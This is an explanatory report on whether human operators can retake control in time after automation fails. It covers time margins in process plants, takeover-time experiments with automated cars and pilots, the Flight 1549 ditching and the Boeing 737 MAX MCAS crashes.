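# Can operators regain control in time once an automated system has failed?

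## The time a failure leaves and the time people need

Automated control systems fly aircraft, drive trains, balance the supply of electricity and keep chemical reactors at a steady temperature. People usually stay on hand to take control when the automation fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. This transfer of control is called a takeover. A takeover prevents an accident only if it comes soon enough, so the safety of many systems depends on whether people can stop a failure in less time than it takes to become irreversible.

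The *available time* runs from the start of a failure until the harm can no longer be prevented. The *required time* is the time people need to notice the failure, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, plus the time the system takes to respond. The *margin* is the available time minus the required time. If it is negative, recovery comes too late, however well the operators perform.

The *point of no return* is the moment after which no action by an operator can prevent the harm. It comes a little before the available time runs out, because machinery takes time to respond. Suppose a tank will overflow 30 minutes after its level gauge sticks, and its inlet valve takes two minutes to close. The available time is 30 minutes, but an operator who presses the button to close the valve in minute 29 is too late to prevent a spill.

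### The parts of the required time

Written out in full, the sum is:

Margin = available time − (detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system lag)

Detection lasts from the failure until somebody notices that something is wrong. Diagnosis is working out what has gone wrong. Decision is choosing a remedy, which can be slow even when the diagnosis is quick, because shutting down a plant is expensive and an operator may want a second opinion first. Action is carrying out the remedy. In *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) count walking to the equipment, finding tools and putting on protective clothing as part of the action, and warn that a fire may force a detour.

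The lag at the end, while the equipment responds, is easy to forget because no person is doing anything during it. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) lists typical delays for refinery equipment. A shutdown valve takes half a second to two seconds per inch of its size, and a motor can take minutes to run down. Sensors add a lag at the start. A thermowell, the metal sleeve that shields a temperature probe, delays the reading by 5 to 40 seconds. The process itself also takes time to respond, as when a hot vessel stays hot for a while after the cooling water returns.

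### Where the clock starts

The process industries call the time a failure leaves *process safety time*. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act (Primatech, *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, 2017). A note to the definition makes it a property of the process only, so it does not depend on whether anyone is watching.

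Available time is nearly the same as process safety time, but it can end earlier. A runaway reaction, for example, may become too hot to stop some time before the vessel bursts. Available time ends when the reaction reaches that temperature, whereas process safety time, as worded above, runs until the burst. The more general standard IEC 61508, quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, defines process safety time more like available time, because its definition ends when the preventive action has to be complete.

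The starting point causes more trouble. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) quote the standard's definition of process safety time, which starts at the failure, but they calculate it from the alarm set point. They divide the difference between the alarm value and the dangerous value by the rate of change. In one of their cases, a compressor's discharge temperature is normally 62 °C, the alarm is set at 80 °C and the design limit is 120 °C. If the temperature rose steadily (their simulation does not assume that it does), it would rise 18 of the 58 degrees before the alarm sounded, and the calculation would leave out nearly a third of the available time.

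Engineers have a decent reason for starting the count late. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for IEC 61511, explained this reason in a January 2025 talk published by his consultancy, Kenexis. In his example, a cooling pump fails on a reactor. The coolant coasts for a while, heat builds up, the temperature climbs past its normal range to the trip point, and the probe inside its thermowell registers the rise after a lag. All of that may take minutes, and a safety device that triggers on temperature can't act until they have passed. Marszal therefore wants the requirement for such devices to refer to a shorter figure, the "maximum equipment response time", and he expected the next edition of the standard to adopt it. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition.

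Marszal is right for somebody buying a valve, but the minutes lost before the alarm matter when asking whether people can regain control, because designers can win back some of them with a lower alarm setting, a faster sensor or a second measurement. An analyst who starts the clock at the alarm leaves those minutes out. The worst case is an alarm that fails altogether, because the clock then never starts and the analyst cannot calculate the available time, even though the tank is still filling.

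Nuclear practice shows that counting from the failure and counting from the operators' cue can give the same margin, provided the analyst accounts for the silent period before the cue. EPRI and NRC start with a "system time window", which runs from the start of the event until irreversible damage. They subtract the delay before the operators acknowledge the cue and call the remainder the time available. If the cue is a low-level alarm on a tank, for instance, the delay is the time the tank takes to drain to that level. In one of their illustrations, the window is six hours, the cue comes after 90 minutes and the response takes 35 minutes. They count 270 minutes available and 35 required, which leaves a margin of 235 minutes. Counting from the failure gives the same margin, with 360 minutes available and 125 required.

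The shorter figure is misleading when quoted alone. An earlier NRC guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), measures available time from when the cue is presented. A plant with a prompt alarm and a plant with a very late one could then report the same required time, even though only the first was safe. From here on, available time runs from the failure, and a late alarm counts as slow detection.

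### Why the average is the wrong design figure

The required time, so far given as a single number, varies in practice from crew to crew and from day to day. Human-reliability researchers study task times as distributions, as Yang, Boring and Park do in *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*. A worked example, with illustrative numbers that describe no particular plant, shows how much this variation matters.

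We assume that the alarm sounds at the moment of failure and that the time operators need follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. This distribution has no values below zero and a long tail of slow responses, which seems reasonable for people dealing with a fault, though the exact shape is an assumption. If the median is 4 minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, about two thirds of responses take between 1.8 and 8.9 minutes.

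If A is the available time in minutes, the chance of being too late is

P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(A / 4) / 0.8 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With 10 minutes available, ln(10/4) is 0.916. Dividing by 0.8 gives 1.15, and about 13% of a bell curve lies above that point.

| Available time | Chance of being too late |
| --- | --- |
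| 4 minutes (the median response) | 50% |
| 5.5 minutes (the mean response) | 34% |
| 10 minutes | 13% |
| 20 minutes | 2% |
| 26 minutes | 1% |

If a designer measured an average response time of 5.5 minutes and ensured that every failure left operators that long, they would still respond too late about one time in three. Reducing that risk to 1% requires allowing more than six times the median response time. The spread of response times, which an average doesn't show, matters as much as the median. If better training or clearer displays halved the log standard deviation to 0.4 without changing the median, the chance of responding too late with 10 minutes available would fall from 13% to about 1%.

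The same figures can be used to estimate the effect of a late alarm. If a failure leaves 20 minutes to regain control and the alarm sounds after 10, the operators' chance of being too late rises from 2% to 13%, even though they respond just as quickly. If the alarm sounds after 16 minutes, the chance is 50%. The operators wouldn't notice the delay, because for them the emergency begins when the alarm sounds.

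The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones, a difference that an average obscures. An action is *feasible* if people can complete it within the available time, which a crew can show by succeeding once in three attempts. It is *reliable* only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. The NRC's guide lists some ways a real fire can differ from a demonstration: locked doors, a stiff handwheel, bad radio contact, smoke, noise, and a worker who is at the far side of the plant when the call comes. All are common problems, and each moves the response time toward the slow end of the range.

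In an example from EPRI and NRC, the quickest crews align a certain valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but records from 65 crews show that all of them finished within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes. If 30 minutes were available and the cue were immediate, an analyst who used 20 would report ten minutes to spare, but the slowest crew would finish five minutes late. EPRI and NRC add that the analyst doesn't need to find the exact range when the window is many hours long.

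### Wiener on machines too fast to stop

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, described the basic problem before most of these industries had computers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) responded to the common reassurance that people can always interfere with machines because people build them. He granted that we may eventually be able to understand any machine we make, but argued that nothing guarantees we can understand what it is doing in less time than it takes to do it. Machines work faster than people over a limited range of tasks, even when they are no more intelligent. Human criticism of a machine may therefore be valid but come too late to be useful. Wiener compared the situation to a driver who reacts to what he sees, but whose car may hit the wall before he can stop it.

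The second step in Wiener's argument is that people act on feedback. Even if some action would change the machine's course, they may lack the data to see that it is necessary. He compares this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they can no longer sense the position of their body. Likewise, we may not know "until too late" when to use an off switch. Diagnosis can take too long even when a remedy exists. Wiener retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom nearly drowns him, and remarks that a boy who had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library might have drowned before he found it.

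Wiener concluded that if an action is "fast and irrevocable", we had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose we gave the machine is the one we really want. That follows for the cases he describes, but it is less clear how many such cases there are, since the article contains no measurements and is mainly about machines that learn, such as the draughts-playing programs of the day. In one of his examples, the problem is a lack of information rather than speed. A bottle factory set to maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months was plenty of time to act, but he did not know that he needed to.

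### Bainbridge on the operator who is left over

Wiener's argument is mostly about the time available, which shrinks as machines get faster. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added that automation also increases the time operators need. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck, begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rare and difficult cases they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little thought is given to supporting him.

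Several things then slow this operator down. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, then struggle to tell whether the fault or his own actions are causing the oscillation. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. The operator also needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from automation at once doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

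Automation also makes failures harder to detect. Citing earlier vigilance studies, she argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring must therefore be left to an alarm, and someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for a growing fault and holding the readings steady until the fault exceeds what it can correct. By then much of the available time has gone, and the plant is already close to its limits when the operator takes over.

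Bainbridge sorted the remedies by how fast a failure unfolds, and did not conclude that people should leave the control room. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. In this report's terms, automatic protection (equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts on it without a person) brings the system to a safe state (a condition in which it can remain without further harm). An aircraft in flight has no safe state within reach. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures between these speeds, operators can "buy time" with thoroughly practised responses, but only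 if they train frequently on a realistic simulator, and only for kinds of failure that somebody foresaw.

Her paper reports no experiment and does not estimate how much slower a takeover becomes, but it explains why a response time measured on practised, alert operators will make the system look better than it is. Better automation fails less often, so operators get less practice, which is why she thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. In the lognormal example, less practice would increase both the median response time and the spread. Not all such variation is a defect, because it includes crews that improvise a rescue as well as crews that respond very slowly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the usual remedies of training, procedures and design would seldom work without people's ability to vary what they do.

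### Three ways to be too late

A negative margin can arise in three ways. In the first, *no time to act*, the available time is shorter than even a prompt and correct response would take. Better alarms and better operators cannot help much here, and the options are automatic protection or a system that fails more slowly.

Sometimes a failure leaves operators minutes or hours to act, but without a warning, that time passes before they detect the problem. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, Akintoye and Harrow recount, a failed level sensor kept an alarm silent while a fuel tank filled. EPRI and NRC conclude that a nuclear safety analysis may not give any credit for operator action without a cue, however much time is available.

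Sometimes operators have *enough time and warning but make a wrong diagnosis*, so they treat the wrong fault. EPRI and NRC describe an operator who responds to a false high-temperature alarm by following the procedure and shutting down a working pump. Operators lose the time they spend on such a mistake and on discovering it, and then they have to start the diagnosis again. The mistake can also shorten the available time if the plant needed that pump.

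It is sometimes hard to tell whether a failure left people too little time or the warning came too late. When an alarm sounds with only two of thirty minutes left, the person who hears it feels as if the failure left no time. But if people could have prevented the harm given a clear warning at the moment of failure, the problem was the lack of a timely warning.

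## How long people take to regain control in experiments

The worked example above used an invented spread of response times. Experimenters have measured real ones, mostly in drivers of automated cars and, less often, in airline pilots. Drivers usually have a simple task, which is to brake or steer when the car warns them. Pilots more often have to work out what has gone wrong first, and they tend to take longer.

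### Drivers taking over from automated cars

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. They measured the time from the car's request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

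The standard deviation around that mean, 1.45 seconds, describes how much the group averages differ from one another, and individual drivers differ by more. The experiments also differed widely. In one of the fastest, volunteers had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In one of the slowest, the car gave a 60-second countdown and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds, though they may well have been able to do so sooner.

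Drivers generally take longer to respond when they are warned earlier. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier experiments, in which the warning usually came 3, 4, 6 or 7 seconds before the car reached its limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the average response times for these warnings were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively.

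Eriksson and Stanton then ran an experiment with no emergency. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator at 70 mph either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the car prompted them to take over. The engineering magazine Eureka reported that they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. In its announcement, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton advised designers to consider the range of times as well as the average.

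The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to respond faster. Drawing on braking research, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so, and response times in an unhurried experiment reflect both. The time a person needs therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation seems. A driver who underestimates the urgency of an emergency could respond at the same unhurried pace, and this experiment is a better guide to that case than one in which a crash is visibly seconds away.

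*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a takeover time that would suit all situations. It cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the review puts the overall average at 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's collection. The people in the manufacturers' cars may have been trained drivers who were watching for trouble, in which case their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

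*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested real vehicles in situations beyond their automation's limits. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. Even at the fast figure of 2.72 seconds, a driver who waited for the request would act more than two seconds after the car had left the lane. Only a driver who was already watching the road could have caught the drift in time.

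### Touching the wheel and controlling the car

The international standard for these experiments, ISO 21959, ends the takeover time at "the start of manual driving". Liang and colleagues explain that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The time people take to get their hands and feet into position changes little from one situation to another, so studies that use the first endpoint will report similar times for easy and difficult takeovers.

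Neither reading shows when the driver has the car under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) measured this in 704 takeovers by 58 volunteers. They played a puzzle game on a smartphone while a simulated car drove itself through a town. Five seconds before the automation reached its limit, the car beeped and showed a countdown. The researchers then recorded steering, speed, gaze, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance in short time windows, and called a measure stable once it no longer differed from its values in later windows.

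The drivers' eyes settled on the road about two seconds after the takeover. Their pupil size, which increases under mental load, settled after about six seconds. Steering became steady after about eight seconds and speed after eight to ten. Skin conductance, a sign of stress, had not settled when the measurements ended.

These times are measured from the takeover, not the warning. Adding the 2.7-second average from Zhang and colleagues gives nearly 11 seconds from the warning to steady steering, but designers of such experiments commonly allow only about six seconds before the hazard. Six seconds can still be enough, because a driver can sometimes avoid a crash by braking hard, well before the steering is steady. But braking alone is not enough when the driver has to make a controlled lane change between other cars. Gruden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some drivers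 pressed the brake, which is usually counted as taking over, but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

The eight seconds is probably an underestimate for many people, because it is when the group average stopped changing. In an experiment by Zhang et al. that Gruden and colleagues cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after a takeover. Kim et al. had drivers say "stable" when they felt able to handle everything, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. People presumably wait until they are sure before saying so, which would make these times somewhat longer than they needed to regain control.

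The time drivers take to understand the situation is harder to measure than the time they take to steer, because sensors can't detect understanding. Pupil size shows that mental effort has eased, but a driver who has misunderstood the situation may also relax. Tan and Zhang, also cited by Gruden and colleagues, varied the warning time and found that drivers were most aware of the situation when they had 16 to 30 seconds. Sanghavi et al. found that drivers reacted fastest with a three-second warning but most safely with a seven-second one, so a short takeover time can be a sign that the warning came too late.

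### What makes people slower

Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected compared two conditions within the same experiment, and those comparisons give the best available estimates of how much time each factor adds to regaining control.

| Condition that slows the driver | Average added time |
| --- | --- |
| Warning by a visual signal only, compared with sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
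| More time available before the limit | 1.35 s |
| A device held in the hand | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 s |
| No request from the car | 0.58 s |
| A request the driver could not anticipate* | 0.54 s |
| Other traffic* | 0.49 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

The effects compound. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to the logarithm of the takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed amount. In their baseline case, the situation is urgent, the request includes a sound, the driver is looking at something hands-free and there is no traffic to consider. The predicted average is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, nearby vehicles by 1.20 and the lack of a sound by 1.24, so a driver with all three problems would take

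2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.24 ≈ 4.0 seconds

on average. This is an extrapolation, because the model assumes that the factors don't make each other worse. If a silent warning is especially easy to miss while looking at a phone, the true figure is higher.

The one-second difference between a first and a second takeover deserves more attention than it usually gets, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. The averages therefore include many responses by people who had just practised. A driver whose car has driven faultlessly for a year has had no such practice. Participants also know that something will probably happen, so they are waiting for it even on their first takeover.

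Evidence on long passive monitoring is limited. Zhang and colleagues had to leave the duration of automated driving out of their analysis because so many papers did not report it. In one experiment that Gruden and colleagues review, Feldhütter et al. compared 5 minutes of automated driving with 20. They found no difference in overall takeover performance, but drivers were slower to look at the road after 20 minutes. In another, Bourrelly et al. found that performance worsened after longer periods, which Gruden and colleagues attribute to fatigue or something similar.

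Twenty minutes is also shorter than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching, so the driving experiments can't refute her argument and give only a weak estimate of the effect. A comparison between levels of automation likewise suggests that inattention slows drivers. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who must watch the road throughout take 1.62 seconds to regain control, while those allowed to look away take 2.15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer warnings and handheld devices may partly explain this gap, so inattention may not account for all of it.

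An ambiguous or weak cue also slows the response. A driver who is looking elsewhere can hear a sound or feel a vibration but may miss a light on the dashboard. In a laboratory test with 30 participants, *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time* found that shorter, more closely spaced cockpit alerts produced faster responses, though the gains shrank as the signals became more compressed. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the warning time grows beyond what the driver needs, but become worse again if it is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it, as can also happen with nurses and hospital alarms, which a later section discusses.

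Published averages can also leave out the slowest responses, because a driver who never reacts produces no takeover time. If 19 of 20 volunteers take over in an average of 2.7 seconds and the last one hits the obstacle, the study will report a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, even though one takeover in 20 failed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They found that conditions with longer averages also had wider spreads (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some information about the slower responses. But they warn against using their results to decide how much warning is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

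### Pilots who do not expect the failure

Few measurements of pilots' response times have been published. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) explain that manufacturers sometimes measure response times when they develop new systems but treat the results as proprietary. The most detailed breakdown the reviewers found comes from simulations of one aircraft in the early 1980s. When an alert called for immediate action, pilots took two to three seconds to notice it, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it.

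People take 8 to 11 seconds in total to regain control, and the decision accounts for more than half of that time. The total is at least twice the four seconds that Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX.

Pilots can be much faster when the cue tells them what to do. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System orders pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. In an early simulation, they moved the controls one to seven seconds after the order. In a later one, pilots received several orders each, with a preliminary warning 40 seconds before the order, and responded in under two seconds on average. Both changes made the order less surprising, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from practice. Pilots were slower when a new order reversed the previous one.

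Cardosi and colleagues describe an experiment by Dehais and colleagues on how pilots respond when the automation does something they don't understand. Air traffic control told pilots in a simulator to speed up and descend. Doing both would have made the aircraft too fast, so the automation levelled it off. Only 7 of the 16 pilots correctly assessed the situation and reduced speed, after an average of 18 seconds. As in the driving studies, the average covers only the people who succeeded. When the display alerted pilots to the conflict between their input and the automation, all of them responded correctly, and sooner.

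These pilots had between 15 and 700 hours of experience with automated functions, and the study did not examine whether experience helped. It was a small trial of a display, so the 7 out of 16 is not a failure rate for airline crews. The improvement is more informative because it suggests that most of the delay was in diagnosing the problem, and that the pilots could carry out the remedy as soon as they knew they needed it.

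Direct comparisons between expected and unexpected emergencies are harder to find. An older laboratory report, *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, notes that people generally accept that responses to unexpected events take longer, but that data on rare events are lacking. Cardosi and colleagues cite a 2023 simulator study by Clewley and Nixon in which unusual events led to more errors and longer response times than a random selection of safety events. This supports the general belief, though unusual events may also be more difficult for reasons other than surprise.

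Fright may add further delay. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study by Gillen with forty two-pilot crews, and reports his remark that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, a figure he based on other people's research. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013), which draws on interviews, accident reports and a simulator experiment, describes airline pilots who reacted wrongly or did not react in time when a critical event surprised them. An impaired pilot can still act, so it would be wrong to add 30 seconds to every response time. But the possible impairment makes the first half-minute of an emergency a bad time to require pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar problem.

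Simulator experiments understate how long people take to respond. David Woods, who has studied people and complex machines for over 40 years, told Aviation Week in *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1* that pilots usually respond faster in a simulator than in flight, and that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might even take twice as long in flight. His figure is a rule of thumb. The same article gives flight-recorder data from eight real take-offs that crews abandoned, in which pilots reacted after 4.1 to 9.2 seconds, averaging 6.5 seconds. Eight events are too few to show how slow the slowest crews might be.

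Results from volunteers also call for caution. Forty KLM pilots took training in managing startle as part of a test for the European regulator EASA, and all of them had volunteered. Volunteers may be more interested in emergencies than their colleagues are, and they know that one is coming. Cardosi and colleagues advise treating any simulator performance as the "best case".

### Could Flight 1549 have returned to LaGuardia?

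The tests that followed the Hudson River ditching show the effect of a few seconds' thought most clearly. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of large birds soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the river. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* records that everyone on board got out.

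Investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. CBS News reported that pilots in Airbus's simulators in Toulouse repeatedly turned back and landed at LaGuardia, but they had to turn at once, and a real flight that did so would barely have made it. The simulator pilots knew what had failed and where they were going, so the time they needed covered only the action and the aircraft's response, not detection, diagnosis or decision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, made the same objection in documents quoted by CBS News, saying that an immediate turn leaves out the time a crew needs to recognise the bird strike and choose a course.

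The investigators therefore also used a delay of 35 seconds. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines* (2010), the NTSB's accident report, reproduces the airline's checklist for a double engine failure, which gives a typical descent of 1,600 feet per minute at the best gliding speed and a range of about 2.5 miles per 1,000 feet. At those rates, the aircraft would lose roughly 930 feet in 35 seconds, or about 2.3 miles of glide, and Flight 1549 was heading away from the airport at the time. A return that barely succeeds with an immediate turn would therefore fail after a 35-second delay.

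Cardosi and colleagues point out that the NTSB did not base the 35 seconds on referenced data. The allowance seems reasonable compared with the 8 to 11 seconds for a clear alert and the 18 seconds for a puzzling one, because the crew had to recognise the damage to both engines and then choose where to land. But nobody measured how long unsuspecting crews take in this situation, so we don't know how likely another crew would have been to decide in 15 seconds, or in 60.

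The flight recorder shows that the crew set both thrust levers to idle, an early step in restarting the engines, about 50 seconds after the birds struck. About 86 seconds later, they switched off the left engine's master switch to attempt a restart. Other actions came sooner, such as the captain starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, immediately after the engines lost thrust. These times don't show when he ruled out LaGuardia. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", since an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land.

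Training helped the crew with part of the task. The first officer had just finished his course and recognised at once which checklist applied. But Airbus had written that checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew ran out of time during the first of its three parts. US Airways began the corresponding simulator exercise at 25,000 feet and always let the pilots restart an engine, so they never had to land without engine power. None of the A320 operators the NTSB contacted trained pilots for a double engine failure at low altitude.

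## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the A320 pitch-down of 2025

The first officer of Flight 1549 knew at once which checklist applied. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 had minutes to act but no clear picture of what was wrong. A function in the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, while the same fault set off other alarms indicating problems with airspeed and altitude. The crashes killed 346 people. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 also pitched down without any command from its pilots, but its automation corrected the error within about five seconds, leaving the crew no useful time to act.

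### How MCAS worked

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing called the stabilizer, with a hinged flap, the elevator, along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column. They also adjust the angle of the whole stabilizer, using electric switches on the control wheel, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. This adjustment is called trim. If the stabilizer is angled too far toward nose-down, a pilot has to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

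Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 had. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trimmed the stabilizer nose-down. Boeing first intended MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones.

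MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully up and the reading exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down, and moved it back once the reading fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

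When the sensor works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack, and MCAS moves the stabilizer back once the angle falls below the threshold. In the crashes, the sensor was stuck at a high value, so MCAS never moved the stabilizer back, and each correction by the pilots gained them five seconds before MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Three flights with the same false reading

This fault occurred on three flights. The first was the Lion Air flight immediately before the Indonesian crash, with the same aircraft but a different crew.

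| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left sensor read higher than right by | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| First automatic nose-down trim | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Electric trim cut out | after several activations | no | after two activations |
| Outcome | landed | 189 died | 157 died |

On each flight, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, switched on around lift-off. The airspeed and altitude readings on the left side disagreed with those on the right. MCAS could act only once the pilots had raised the flaps, and by the time it did, they already had several warnings to explain.

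The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then moved the two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he knew which system was at fault and disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

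After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system. The NTSB does not list the runaway trim among the problems he reported. The next crew had to diagnose the failure from the beginning.

On Lion Air 610, MCAS first trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. About five seconds after they finished, MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and they corrected it again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they raised the flaps, it activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered every activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected.

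The pilots therefore had about eight minutes between the first activation and the crash, and the previous crew had shown that cutting out the motor would work. But there were more than 20 activations in six minutes, an average of one every 18 seconds or less. The successful pilots in the Dehais study needed that long, on average, to deal with a single puzzling action by the automation, and they didn't have to fight the controls. The repeated interruptions made the eight minutes much less useful than eight uninterrupted minutes would have been.

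Small shortfalls also add up. If the pilots reversed only 80% of each activation, the stabilizer would be out of position by the equivalent of one full activation after five activations, even though they had responded every time.

### Four seconds assumed, more than ten measured

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing had to estimate how dangerous an unintended MCAS activation would be. It classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how much protection a design needs. FAA guidance does not accept a single failure that leads to catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating could have ruled out relying on one sensor.

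The milder rating depended on pilots acting promptly. Boeing told the NTSB that it had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the movement and immediately retrim to relieve the force on the column. It also assumed that if the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and carry out the memorised procedure. In its 2020 report on the MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the assumed response time at four seconds. The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

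One run by one pilot doesn't show how response times vary, but we can see what it would imply. Suppose that ten seconds is the median and that times vary as much as in the lognormal example near the beginning. The share of pilots who respond within four seconds is then

Φ( ln(4 / 10) / 0.8 ) = Φ(−1.15) ≈ 13%

so about seven in eight would miss the assumed time. A test pilot is also likely to know the aircraft better than an airline crew does. Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a motion simulator after it revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, and the classification stayed the same.

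Ethiopian 302's flight recorder shows that the first MCAS activation lasted nine seconds and that the captain began to trim back about three seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the stabilizer started moving, or three times the assumed response time. He may well have pulled on the column sooner, which Boeing would have counted as an initial response. But pulling does not move the stabilizer, so the pilot has to keep pulling until someone corrects the trim.

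Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of the alarms. To reproduce the hazard, the company moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

Several faults might move the stabilizer in the same way, but testing that movement once covers them all only if they change nothing else in the cockpit. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker and the alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The airline crews therefore had to diagnose several apparent problems with a single hidden cause, rather than the one problem the test pilots had.

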